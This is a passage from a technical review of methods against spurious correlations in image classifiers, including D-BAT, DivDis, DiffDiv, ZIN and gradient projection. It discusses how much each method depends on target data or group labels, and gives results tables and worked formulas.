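| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
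| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

On Waterbirds-CC, replacing the best network with the second best lowered D-BAT's score by 10.5 points and DivDis's by 21.1. On Office-Home, the drops were 17.3 and 14.8 points. The best network also differed between the datasets. The transformer pretrained with class labels scored highest on Office-Home, but on Waterbirds-CC it scored lower with DivDis than with ERM.

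ImageNet accuracy did not predict which pretrained model would perform best. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was well behind the best network on both tasks. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet and nearly failed on both tasks with DivDis.

On Waterbirds-CC, diversification more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of the ResNet-50 pretrained with class labels. The DivDis score is lower than the one Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and switched off data augmentation. On Office-Home, most of the accuracy came from the pretrained network. D-BAT raised the best network's accuracy by 3.3 points, and DivDis scored below ERM for seven of the ten networks, even though the comparison used DivDis's best head.

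Training more predictors did not close the gap to the best pretrained network. With the second-best pretrained networks on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1% with two to five predictors, and its third, fourth and fifth predictors each scored about 45%. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7%, and it got worse with many more heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the loss over all pairs of heads makes it hard to optimise. Lee and colleagues had found that four heads did better than two on image collages, but those collages were designed to have four predictive features.

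### Matching the network to the unlabelled data

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled set. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. They added two artificial spurious labellings of the same images, one that a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple fully connected network) learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. All three labellings agreed on the roughly 12,000 training images.

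They made two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In each, one spurious labelling always contradicted the correct labels and the other was unrelated to them. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy in per cent.

| Labelling that contradicts the correct labels | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the MLP learns easily | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The one the ResNet-18 learns easily | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT worked when the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut its first network had learned. Changing only these images reversed the ranking of the architectures. A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed the same reversal, although the transformer still reached 68.1% on its unfavourable set. The experiment is a deliberate worst case and covers only D-BAT, but it shows that an unlabelled set has no single spurious ratio $s$, because the ratio depends on the rule the first network uses.

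### Generated and transformed inputs

Several later methods try to avoid collecting target inputs. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) propose one, DiffDiv, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. DiffDiv first trains a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the source images. It then trains an ensemble of classifiers to disagree on 3,000 images that the diffusion model generates.

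This works only if the generator produces combinations that are missing from its training data. Early in training, its images are varied but unrealistic. Later, it produces realistic images with new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the source data. With more training, it reproduces the source correlations almost exactly. The length of training therefore helps determine the spurious ratio of the generated set.

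Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks on three datasets in which all the listed features were completely correlated. They tested each network on data where only one feature determined the label, and recorded the feature that gave it the highest accuracy. The table shows the percentage of networks that still relied on the main shortcut. The ranges cover the results for five disagreement losses.

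| Dataset and shortcut | No diversification | Real images with decorrelated features | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, colour | 100 | 84–99 | 89–96 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 100 | 62–94 | 77–98 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 100 | 86–100 | 91–100 |

These results do not support the abstract's claim that the method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues", because most networks still relied on the shortcut. A few networks out of 100 that avoid it could be enough if a user can find them, but those networks may not be accurate. The loss that moved the most CelebA networks away from pale skin also lowered average accuracy on source-like data from 85.7% to 65.0% in a two-class task.

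DiffDiv also needs more information than its training loss uses. Scimeca and colleagues tuned the disagreement weight on real images with decorrelated features. For the coloured shapes, they used a classifier trained on all feature combinations to find the useful stage of generator training. They suggest that ensemble diversity and source validation accuracy together could replace this classifier. Choosing one network from the ensemble would still require target labels or a person who knows which feature matters.

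Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead encourage disagreement on difficult training images. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ the average loss in the batch, the disagreement term for that image has the weight

$$w_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

An image with four times the average loss has a weight of 2 when the average is 2, and a weight of 8 when the average falls to 0.5. So disagreement matters more as the ensemble's errors become a better sign of difficulty.

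This change let Rubinstein and colleagues diversify ensembles on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. To save computation, they trained only the last two layers of a large pretrained transformer and compared one random pair of ensemble members per batch. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify, a single model was 37.9% accurate. Averaging the predictions of five diversified models gave 43.0%, and averaging 50 gave 50.6%. With images from another shifted dataset as unlabelled data, ensembles of five models reached 37.8% using D-BAT's loss and 36.3% using DivDis.

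Training the averaged ensemble requires no target inputs or labels, but picking its best single member for each test set, as some experiments did, requires target labels. Difficult training images help the ensemble avoid a shortcut only if some of them contradict it. When the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, none do, and the difficult images may just be ambiguous or mislabelled. Encouraging disagreement on training images can also make members disagree on ordinary ones. In one configuration tuned to detect corrupted images, all five members usually gave different classes even to ordinary validation images.

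To detect unfamiliar inputs, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to predict the correct labels on clean training images and to disagree on blurred ones. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. This needs only source data, but a blurred image of a waterbird on water still shows the bird on water, so the method is unlikely to separate bird from background.

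### Changes to the disagreement loss and the final choice

Other work keeps the target inputs and changes the objective. Daniels and colleagues propose selective disagreement, which suits unlabelled sets where only some inputs have conflicting features. Training still requires enough of these inputs to find another predictor.

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) examine whether disagreement losses lead to the intended result even with unlimited data. They study the disagreement discrepancy, which is how often two predictors disagree on target inputs minus how often they disagree on source inputs. Gradient descent cannot optimise this quantity directly, so practical methods use smooth losses. Marchant and colleagues prove that two existing losses can be fully optimised without maximising the discrepancy. They do not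 prove this for D-BAT's loss, but note that it has no guarantee either.

One of the two losses shows why the number of classes matters. For $K$ classes and a reference label $y$, it is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the other classes $c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Suppose an input has weight $a$ in the source loss, which favours $y$, and weight $b$ in the disagreement loss. The combined loss is lowest at

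$$p_y=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad p_c=\frac{b}{(K-1)(a+b)}\quad\text{for }c\ne y.$$

Disagreement increases the discrepancy whenever $b>a$. But $y$ remains the most probable class until $b>(K-1)a$, because the loss spreads the remaining probability over all the other classes. With $K=10$, $a=1$ and $b=2$, the predictor gives $y$ a probability of 0.33 and every other class 0.07, so it still predicts $y$ even though disagreeing would increase the discrepancy.

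The replacement loss provably avoids this problem when paired with cross-entropy. It produced a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the tests. These tests measured the discrepancy to estimate errors and detect harmful shifts, so they do not show that the new loss would make D-BAT more accurate. The method still needs unlabelled target inputs.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) instead changes the step after diversification. It weights each head by how well it fits a small labelled target sample, without retraining the network. This avoids relying on a single head when several are partly right. It needs the same kind of labels as disambiguation in DivDis.

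### What a user can check before choosing a method

To choose between D-BAT and DivDis, a user would need to know the spurious ratio $s$, defined as the accuracy on the unlabelled inputs of the rule that the first network has learned. If the network follows this rule on every input, estimating $s$ is the same as estimating the network's target accuracy.

Unlabelled data cannot, in general, determine which rule fits the task. Suppose bird and background are completely correlated in the source data, and the unlabelled set contains all four combinations equally often. The background rule has $s=0.5$ if the task is to identify the bird and $s=1$ if the task is to identify the background. The source labels and unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two tasks.

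As in the theory behind D-BAT, an assumption about the correct classifier can provide a bound. Let $h$ be the trained network, and let $h'$ be another predictor trained to maximise its disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(h,h')$ with $h$. If the correct classifier has no larger a discrepancy with $h$ than $h'$ does, then

$$\text{target error of }h\;\le\;\text{source error of }h+\Delta(h,h').$$

For example, suppose $h$ has a 2% source error, and the two predictors disagree on 1% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. The target error is then at most 41%, and a network that follows its shortcut would have $s\ge0.59$. *ODD* (2025) argues that the assumption is reasonable because a flexible set of functions probably contains one with a larger discrepancy than the correct classifier. Confirming the assumption for a particular dataset would require target labels.

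A random sample of $m$ labelled examples gives a direct estimate of $s$ with standard error $\sqrt{s(1-s)/m}$. At $s=0.5$, this is 12.5 percentage points for 16 labels and 5 for 100. Sixteen labels are therefore enough to distinguish a balanced set from one that almost always follows the shortcut, but not to reliably distinguish $s=0.5$ from $s=0.7$. Benoit and colleagues suggest using an estimate of $s$ to mix the two losses, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio.

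*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) tries to automate the choice of training method by learning which one works best for datasets with given properties. It describes datasets using attribute annotations, which a user who does not know the spurious feature cannot supply. It also covers only binary labels and attributes, and its selector still needs testing on real tasks.

Comparing pretrained networks reliably also requires labelled target examples. A user with several hundred of them, balanced across groups, could use them for last-layer retraining, which does not depend on the spurious ratio of an unlabelled set.

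## Why reliance on downstream information is treated as undesirable

Nearly all the methods described so far need group labels, target inputs or target labels. Yunis calls access to test data "an undesirable assumption" and holds that a learner should extract all the information in a dataset, whatever distribution it is later applied to. Yunis applies this objection to ElRep, D-BAT, DivDis, Project and Probe, and last-layer retraining.

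Other researchers have more specific complaints. The target distribution may be unknown when training begins. The spurious attribute may also be unknown, or too expensive to annotate. A model fitted to one target may fail on the next, and methods that received different information are hard to compare. These complaints apply to different methods, and some are much stronger than others.

### Targets that are unknown during training

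Research on domain generalisation assumes that the learner sees labelled data from several source domains but nothing from the domain where it will be tested. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this setting the best approximation to real prediction problems, because practitioners should expect changes that nobody foresaw. A company that sells a diagnostic model to hospitals worldwide, for example, cannot collect images from every future customer before training.

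But they question whether some of the standard tasks are realistic. They note that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. They also see promise in algorithms that adapt to the data at test time.

The strength of this complaint depends on when a method needs the target data. DivDis uses target inputs to train the network, so a new target may require new training. D-BAT also trains on target inputs, although it can use images from another distribution instead, usually with smaller gains. Project and Probe needs target labels only for its last step, which can wait until the target is known. Group DRO needs group labels on the source data but no target data.

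### Spurious attributes that nobody has labelled

Group labels have a different problem, because someone has to identify the spurious attribute before it can be labelled. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues point out that people may notice a bias towards a concept that no existing label covers. Annotation is also expensive, even for validation data alone, since a validation set can be as large as CelebA's, which has about 20,000 images.

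Listing the wrong groups can also give false confidence. According to *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021), the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the data. A model can therefore do well in every listed group and still rely on a shortcut that the groups leave out.

Yang and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called Concept DRO. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

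1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Generate 50 images of land backgrounds and 50 of water backgrounds with a text-to-image model.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets in the network's feature space. Its weights give a direction from water to land.
4. Measure how closely the features of each training and validation image align with this direction, and split the images into two clusters by this score.
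5. Combine the inferred background with the known bird label to form groups, then train with Group DRO and choose the checkpoint by accuracy on the inferred groups.

Worst-group accuracy was 5 points higher than JTT's on Waterbirds and 6.5 points higher on CelebA, even though JTT used real group labels for validation. A hundred generated images can thus replace thousands of annotations, but generating them still requires knowing the attribute. Yang and colleagues wrote their prompts knowing that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds show bamboo or broadleaf trees.

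GEORGE, an earlier method in the same comparison, does not require anyone to name the attribute. It clusters the features within each class and treats the clusters as groups. This worked well on coloured digits but much less well on birds and faces, where the features do not form clear clusters.

Target labels also avoid the problem, because the annotator labels the bird and can ignore the background. Someone who has never considered that backgrounds might matter can still label 16 birds for DivDis. There is therefore reason to avoid group labels when the attribute is unknown, and methods that need target data when the target is unknown. Few applications will rule out both kinds of information.

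### Moving from one target to the next

A model chosen for one target can fail on another. Suppose DivDis has produced one head that identifies birds with 90% accuracy on any background and another that uses only the background. In the first target, 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, so the background head is more accurate, and a user with enough labelled examples will select it. If that head is then used on a target with balanced backgrounds, its accuracy drops to 50%. If the user had chosen using the balanced target instead, they would have selected the bird head, which is only five points less accurate than the background head on the first target.

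The problem is most serious when the target sample resembles the source data. It is less serious for methods that optimise worst-group accuracy, because accuracy on any mixture of the listed groups is at least as high as worst-group accuracy.

Diversification is also limited by its unlabelled target set, which Lee and colleagues describe as specifying which differences between functions matter most to the user. If all the target images have similar lighting, nothing encourages the heads to differ in how they respond to lighting, and none of them may work on a later target with different lighting.

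Training on source data alone has the same general problem, because ERM also fits a model to one distribution. A user who expects several targets could keep all the heads and choose among them again for each one, or reuse the projection from Project and Probe. Both options require a few new labels per target.

### Group labels in model selection

The complaint about unfair comparisons is the best supported. A method that doesn't use group labels in its training loss can still depend on them to choose its hyperparameters. The table below, from Lee and colleagues, shows worst-group test accuracy (%) when hyperparameters were chosen by worst-group or by average accuracy.

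| Method | Chosen by worst group, Waterbirds | Chosen by worst group, CelebA | Chosen by average, Waterbirds | Chosen by average, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 44.1 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 36.1 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 55.0 |

CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of training examples. LfF (Learning from Failure) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Like JTT, both train without group labels. Tuning JTT's hyperparameters for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. The resulting 40.6% on CelebA is about the same as the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM.

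Average accuracy can favour the wrong model because the worst group contributes so little to it. In the CelebA figures that Wen and colleagues collected, ERM's average accuracy is 1.9 points higher than upweighting's, but its worst-group accuracy is 38 points lower, so someone choosing by average accuracy would pick ERM. Choosing when to stop training has the same effect as choosing any other hyperparameter, so ERM with ElRep also depended on group labels.

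DivDis was much less sensitive, losing 4.6 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA. But its CelebA score was low either way, 26 points below JTT's with group-based tuning. DivDis also used unlabelled target images and a few target labels, so the "average" columns compare methods that had unequal information.

Lee and colleagues also varied the weights of the two diversity terms on Waterbirds. Settings with high average accuracy on source data tended to have high worst-group accuracy on target data. They conclude that labelled source data are enough to tune DivDis. This conclusion applies to the weights but not to the choice of head, since all the heads are about equally accurate on source data.

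One defence of using labels to choose a head is that earlier methods already use labelled target data for tuning. Choosing one of two heads can carry at most one bit of information from the target labels into the final classifier, whereas choosing among 20 hyperparameter settings can carry up to $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, or about 10 bits if each setting also has 50 possible stopping points. However, one bit can still be decisive if it determines whether the classifier uses the bird or the background.

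### What benchmarks ask of model selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem in domain generalisation. Some papers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so the researchers may have used test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it also requires assumptions about how target data relate to source data. They therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete if it lacks a method for choosing hyperparameters.

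"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that researchers specify a model selection method for every algorithm. If the method uses target data, which the paper calls oracle selection, researchers should say so and limit access to that data. The paper's benchmark, DomainBed, allows 20 queries of the target data per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, and does not allow early stopping.

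DomainBed compares three ways to select a model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), averaged over the choice of test domain. IRM is a method for finding features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every source domain. Colored MNIST is a digit task in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains.

| Data used for selection | Assumption | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ERM | Seven datasets, IRM |
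|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from all source domains | Target data resemble source data | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each source domain left out in turn | All domains come from one distribution of domains | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Held-out target data (oracle) | Target labels are available | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM is 11.7 points when models are selected using target data (oracle selection) and disappears when they are selected using held-out data from the source domains. Tuning IRM but not ERM on target data would produce an apparent gain of 18 points. None of the other eight algorithms beat ERM's average across all seven datasets by more than one point under any selection method. The comparison involved 45,900 trained networks, with every random choice repeated three times.

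Later work has made the rules stricter. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) rejects oracle selection as a basis for comparing algorithms, because algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more ways to exploit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) extends the rule to subpopulation shift, arguing that selection by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection for methods said to need no group information. By this standard, many published JTT results used oracle selection.

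Selecting models using only source data can also bias the choice. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on source validation data often did badly on the test domain. It argues that when the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set, selection favours models that use that correlation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* uses source validation to prevent leaks of test information, but does not claim that it is the only right way to select models.

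The unfair comparisons are therefore a reason to report all the information each method received, including for tuning, and to compare methods that received the same information. Using downstream information in applications is still reasonable, since a hospital that has labelled target images, for example, gains nothing by ignoring them.

### What source data cannot determine

The strongest reply to the objection is that source data alone sometimes cannot determine which feature is right. In the example of cows and camels, suppose one customer wants to classify animals and another wants to classify landscapes. Both supply the same images with the same labels, 0 for cows on grass and 1 for camels on sand. Any training procedure that uses only these data must treat the two customers identically.

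On a photograph of a cow on sand, the customers need opposite answers. If the classifier is right for the first customer on a fraction $a$ of such conflicting images, it is right for the second on $1-a$. Suppose half the target images are conflicting and the classifier is right on all the others. Its accuracies for the two customers are then

$$\frac{1+a}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2-a}{2}.$$

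The two customers' accuracies always add up to 150%, so at least one customer gets 75% or less, and a classifier that is perfect for one scores 50% for the other. More source data or a larger network cannot change this sum. A preference built into the training procedure, such as simplicity bias, can only change which customer benefits.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem can arise without complete correlation. It considers data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each example came from. In the paper, an invariant feature is a direct cause of the label.

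Their example has a binary label $Y$, two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two equally common environments. In one version of the example $X_1$ causes the label, and in the other $X_2$ does. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each feature equals the label.

| | $X_1$ is invariant: $X_1=Y$ | $X_1$ is invariant: $X_2=Y$ | $X_2$ is invariant: $X_1=Y$ | $X_2$ is invariant: $X_2=Y$ |
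|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Environment 2 | 75 | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| Pooled data | 75 | 85 | 75 | 85 |

In both versions the two features are independent once the label is known, so the pooled data have the same distribution. Both features equal the label in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ does in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Environment labels make the versions easy to tell apart, because only the invariant feature predicts the label equally well in both environments.

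Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ its colour. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of the test examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
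| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning) uses the errors of an ERM network to infer environments, then looks for features that are stable across them. It succeeded when the feature the ERM network had learned was spurious and failed when that feature was the right one. ERM and LfF failed in the first case instead. Only IRM, which received the environment labels, did well in both.

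A theorem generalises the example. If the label depends on the invariant features and independent noise, and the spurious features are related to the label, then another process generates the same joint distribution of inputs and labels but has a different set of invariant features. At least one of these was spurious in the original process. The pooled distribution alone therefore cannot identify the invariant features, even with unlimited data.

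This result shows that something beyond the training data is needed, but not that it must be target data. The alternative process in the theorem may be implausible, and a good assumption can rule it out. JTT, for example, assumes that its first network relies mainly on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues accept such assumptions but want researchers to state them openly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that every domain generalisation algorithm assumes some invariance that nobody can test in advance.

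### Times, places and other auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues replace environment labels with auxiliary information $Z$ that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the examples into $K$ environments. For features $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$, it minimises

$$\mathcal R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathcal R_k(\omega,\Phi)-\mathcal R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big],$$

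where $\mathcal R$ is the average loss, $\mathcal R_k$ the part of it from environment $k$, and $\omega_k$ a separate classifier fitted to that environment. The penalty is large if separate classifiers do much better than the shared one, which indicates that the relation between features and label varies. ZIN chooses the division that makes the penalty as large as possible, while the features and the shared classifier adapt to reduce it.

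The method provably finds the invariant features under two main conditions. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest expected loss when predicting $Y$ from $X$. For the invariant features $X_v$, no division may improve the prediction:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division must improve it by at least a constant $C>0$:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C.$$

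In the two-environment example with $X_1$ invariant, knowing the environment does not help to predict $Y$ from $X_1$. With $X_2$ as the predictor, knowing the environment lowers the loss from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference identifies $X_2$ as spurious, but it is small, so detecting it requires a large sample.

The proof covers a simplified setting in which the model selects from a list of separate features, each of which adds some information about the label, and it does not extend to general deep networks. It also requires a rich enough set of classifiers and a suitable $\lambda$. Under similar assumptions, both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. A user cannot satisfy the conditions by computing an unrestricted $Z$ from the inputs and labels, because the division could then reveal the label and make even an invariant feature look unstable.

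The experiments suggest that ordinary metadata can help. One experiment tested smile detection in CelebA faces, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN received annotations such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, but no gender labels. Its accuracy on the worst test distribution was 47.6% with one such annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM with gender labels scored 75.0%.

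Another task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations in Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%, and ZIN with climate variables 62.5%. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate variables because climate is directly related to land cover, which violates the first condition. Choosing suitable metadata therefore requires some knowledge of what causes the label, but not of the target domain.

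Even this kind of information fails under complete correlation. If the background determines the label in every source example, then $H(Y\mid X_s)=0$ and no division can lower it, so the second condition cannot hold, whatever metadata the user has. The remaining options are target labels, an assumption about which feature to prefer, or a person who knows what the task is about and inspects the heads' heat maps.

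### The cost of a few target examples

In many applications, the necessary target data are easy to obtain. Any model in use receives unlabelled target inputs, so a hospital that tries out a classifier will soon have thousands of images from its own scanners. Few labels may be needed, since DivDis used at most 16 in its main experiments.

Such small numbers of labels are enough only if they cover the right images. If 5% of the target images are conflicting, a random sample of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none of them. Active querying avoids this problem, but it can begin only after training. Expert labels may also take time or be unavailable, for example when doctors can confirm a diagnosis only months later.

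Waiting for target data also means that the first users get an uncorrected model. This is acceptable if a trial period is possible and early mistakes do little harm, but less so if the shift is sudden or the first errors are dangerous. In those cases the argument from unknown targets still applies, and developers have to rely on assumptions, metadata or group labels available beforehand.

### Learning features and choosing among them

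Yunis's objection combines two demands that need separate answers. The first is that a network should learn many useful features from its training data, including those that ERM ignores. The second is that it should predict well on the target, which requires choosing or weighting those features. The impossibility results concern this choice and do not rule out a network that represents both the cow and the grass.

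Lee and colleagues agree with much of the first demand. They argue that when source data give no reason to prefer one near-optimal function over another, a learner should keep as wide a range of them as possible. They use target inputs because the set of near-optimal functions is too large to search, whereas predictions on a finite set of images are easy to compare. Better ways to diversify on source data could remove the need for target inputs at this stage, but someone would still have to pick a head.

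"All the information in a dataset" is also hard to define. When the background is completely correlated with the label, a network that uses only the background already captures all the information about the source labels, so the phrase must refer to information in the images themselves. But an image also contains information about the weather, the camera and the angle of the bird's head, and no network needs all of it. A more practical goal is to learn every feature that could predict the label on its own. This requires no target data, but a large network can find many artificial features that also meet this criterion.

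The objection therefore applies more to some methods than to others. D-BAT and DivDis need target inputs to learn their features, so they fall short of what Yunis wants at the learning stage. Last-layer retraining learns its features with ordinary ERM and uses additional labels only to weight them. If those features are incomplete, the cause is the training on source data, and avoiding downstream information would not fix it.

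In Yunis's image experiments, too, the networks learn from source images without any information about the later task, but their out-of-distribution score comes from a linear classifier fitted to labelled images from that task.

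## Learning diverse features from the training data alone

Without downstream information, researchers can still try to train networks to learn the features that ERM ignores. Yunis trains a series of networks on the same source data and prevents each one from using the features that earlier ones relied on. The first test uses MNIST-CIFAR, where each image stacks a digit and a photograph, and either half predicts every source label.

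### Blocking the directions that earlier networks used

The method assumes that a network's most important features correspond to the largest singular values of its weight matrices. It works in rounds:

1. Train a network normally on the source data.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $W=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$ of every weight matrix except the last. For each layer, store the $k$ vectors $v_i$ with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix $\tilde V$.
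3. Start again from new random weights, and remove the stored directions from every gradient:

$$\nabla W\leftarrow\nabla W\,(I-\tilde V\tilde V^\top).$$

4. Add the new network's top $k$ directions to $\tilde V$ and repeat.

The same projection applies to the weights. Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, so the output of the corresponding layer in the next network cannot depend on the input's component along $v_i$.

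Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for the digit and one for the photograph, and the first network uses only the digit. Its top direction is $v=(1,0)$. If the next network's gradient is $(-0.8,-0.1)$, the projection changes it to $(0,-0.1)$, so that network can reduce its loss only by using the photograph. Extreme simplicity bias helps here because if the first network had used both inputs equally, the only direction left would be their difference, which is zero on all the source data when the inputs are completely correlated.

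Yunis used a four-layer fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, $k=3$ and up to 50 rounds. To see which half of the image a network used, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class and kept the label, then did the same with the photograph. If a network uses only the digit, swapping the digit makes it get almost every image wrong, and swapping the photograph makes no difference.

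The networks from the first rounds behaved this way. In later rounds, the error after swapping digits fell below 50% and the error after swapping photographs rose from near zero to above 60%, so these networks depended mainly on the photographs. Training error stayed near zero throughout, but error on ordinary validation images rose because photographs are harder to classify.

In the first round, the top two singular vectors of the first layer's weights were detectors for the two digits. Networks in later rounds used increasingly fine curves in the digits, and the photographs became important only when little of the digit signal was left. The late networks therefore use the photograph because the method has blocked most of the digit information, not because they have learned both.

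Two variations failed. When Yunis flattened each matrix into one long vector before the projection, the networks did not learn to use the photographs, probably because vectors with so many entries can easily be orthogonal. Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively large updates to less prominent directions, did not help either.

Evidence from inside the networks is weaker. A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early networks and 69.3% for late ones, but the late figure has a margin of error of ±3.9 points. Testing untrained networks would show how much of the 65% accuracy comes from training.

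The projection method does not need the target images that DivDis used for the same task, but it produces up to 50 networks and has no rule for choosing among them. Someone who didn't know that the photograph mattered would have no reason to prefer the later networks, which are less accurate on source data.

### Features that separate training runs find by chance

Another way to collect more features is to train the same network several times. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why this can help after a shift even if it does little on source data. For a representation $\Phi$ and a distribution $P$, they define the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach:

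$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(w^\top\Phi(x),y)\big].$$

By their definition, $\Phi_2$ contains all the information in $\Phi_1$ if adding $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$ does not lower this loss, i.e. $C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)=C_P^*(\Phi_2)$. They prove that two representations contain the same information in this sense if both reach the lowest possible loss on $P$. The result holds only for $P$. For example, a digit feature and a photograph feature are equivalent on the source data of MNIST-CIFAR, where either predicts every label, but only one is useful on target data that pair digits and photographs at random.

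In a single training run, a feature that repeats information from other features does not reduce the source loss, and weight decay tends to remove it. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With weight decay, accuracy was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without it, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 91.4%, but CIFAR-100 accuracy rose to 49.7%.

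The main experiment joined the last-layer representations of several ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, and on two other tasks after fitting a linear classifier. iNaturalist 2018 consists of photographs of plants and animals.

| Features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
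| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

The linear classifier has 8,192 features in all three middle rows, so the number of features does not explain the differences between them. Four separate networks, with a quarter of the wide network's parameters, did almost as well as it on ImageNet and 7.9 points better on iNaturalist. They also beat the same architecture trained as a single network, which suggests that joint training discards features that separate runs would keep.

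The separate networks differ only by chance, which is not enough to make them learn different features when one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, as Shah and colleagues showed with ensembles.

### Why orthogonal weights are not enough

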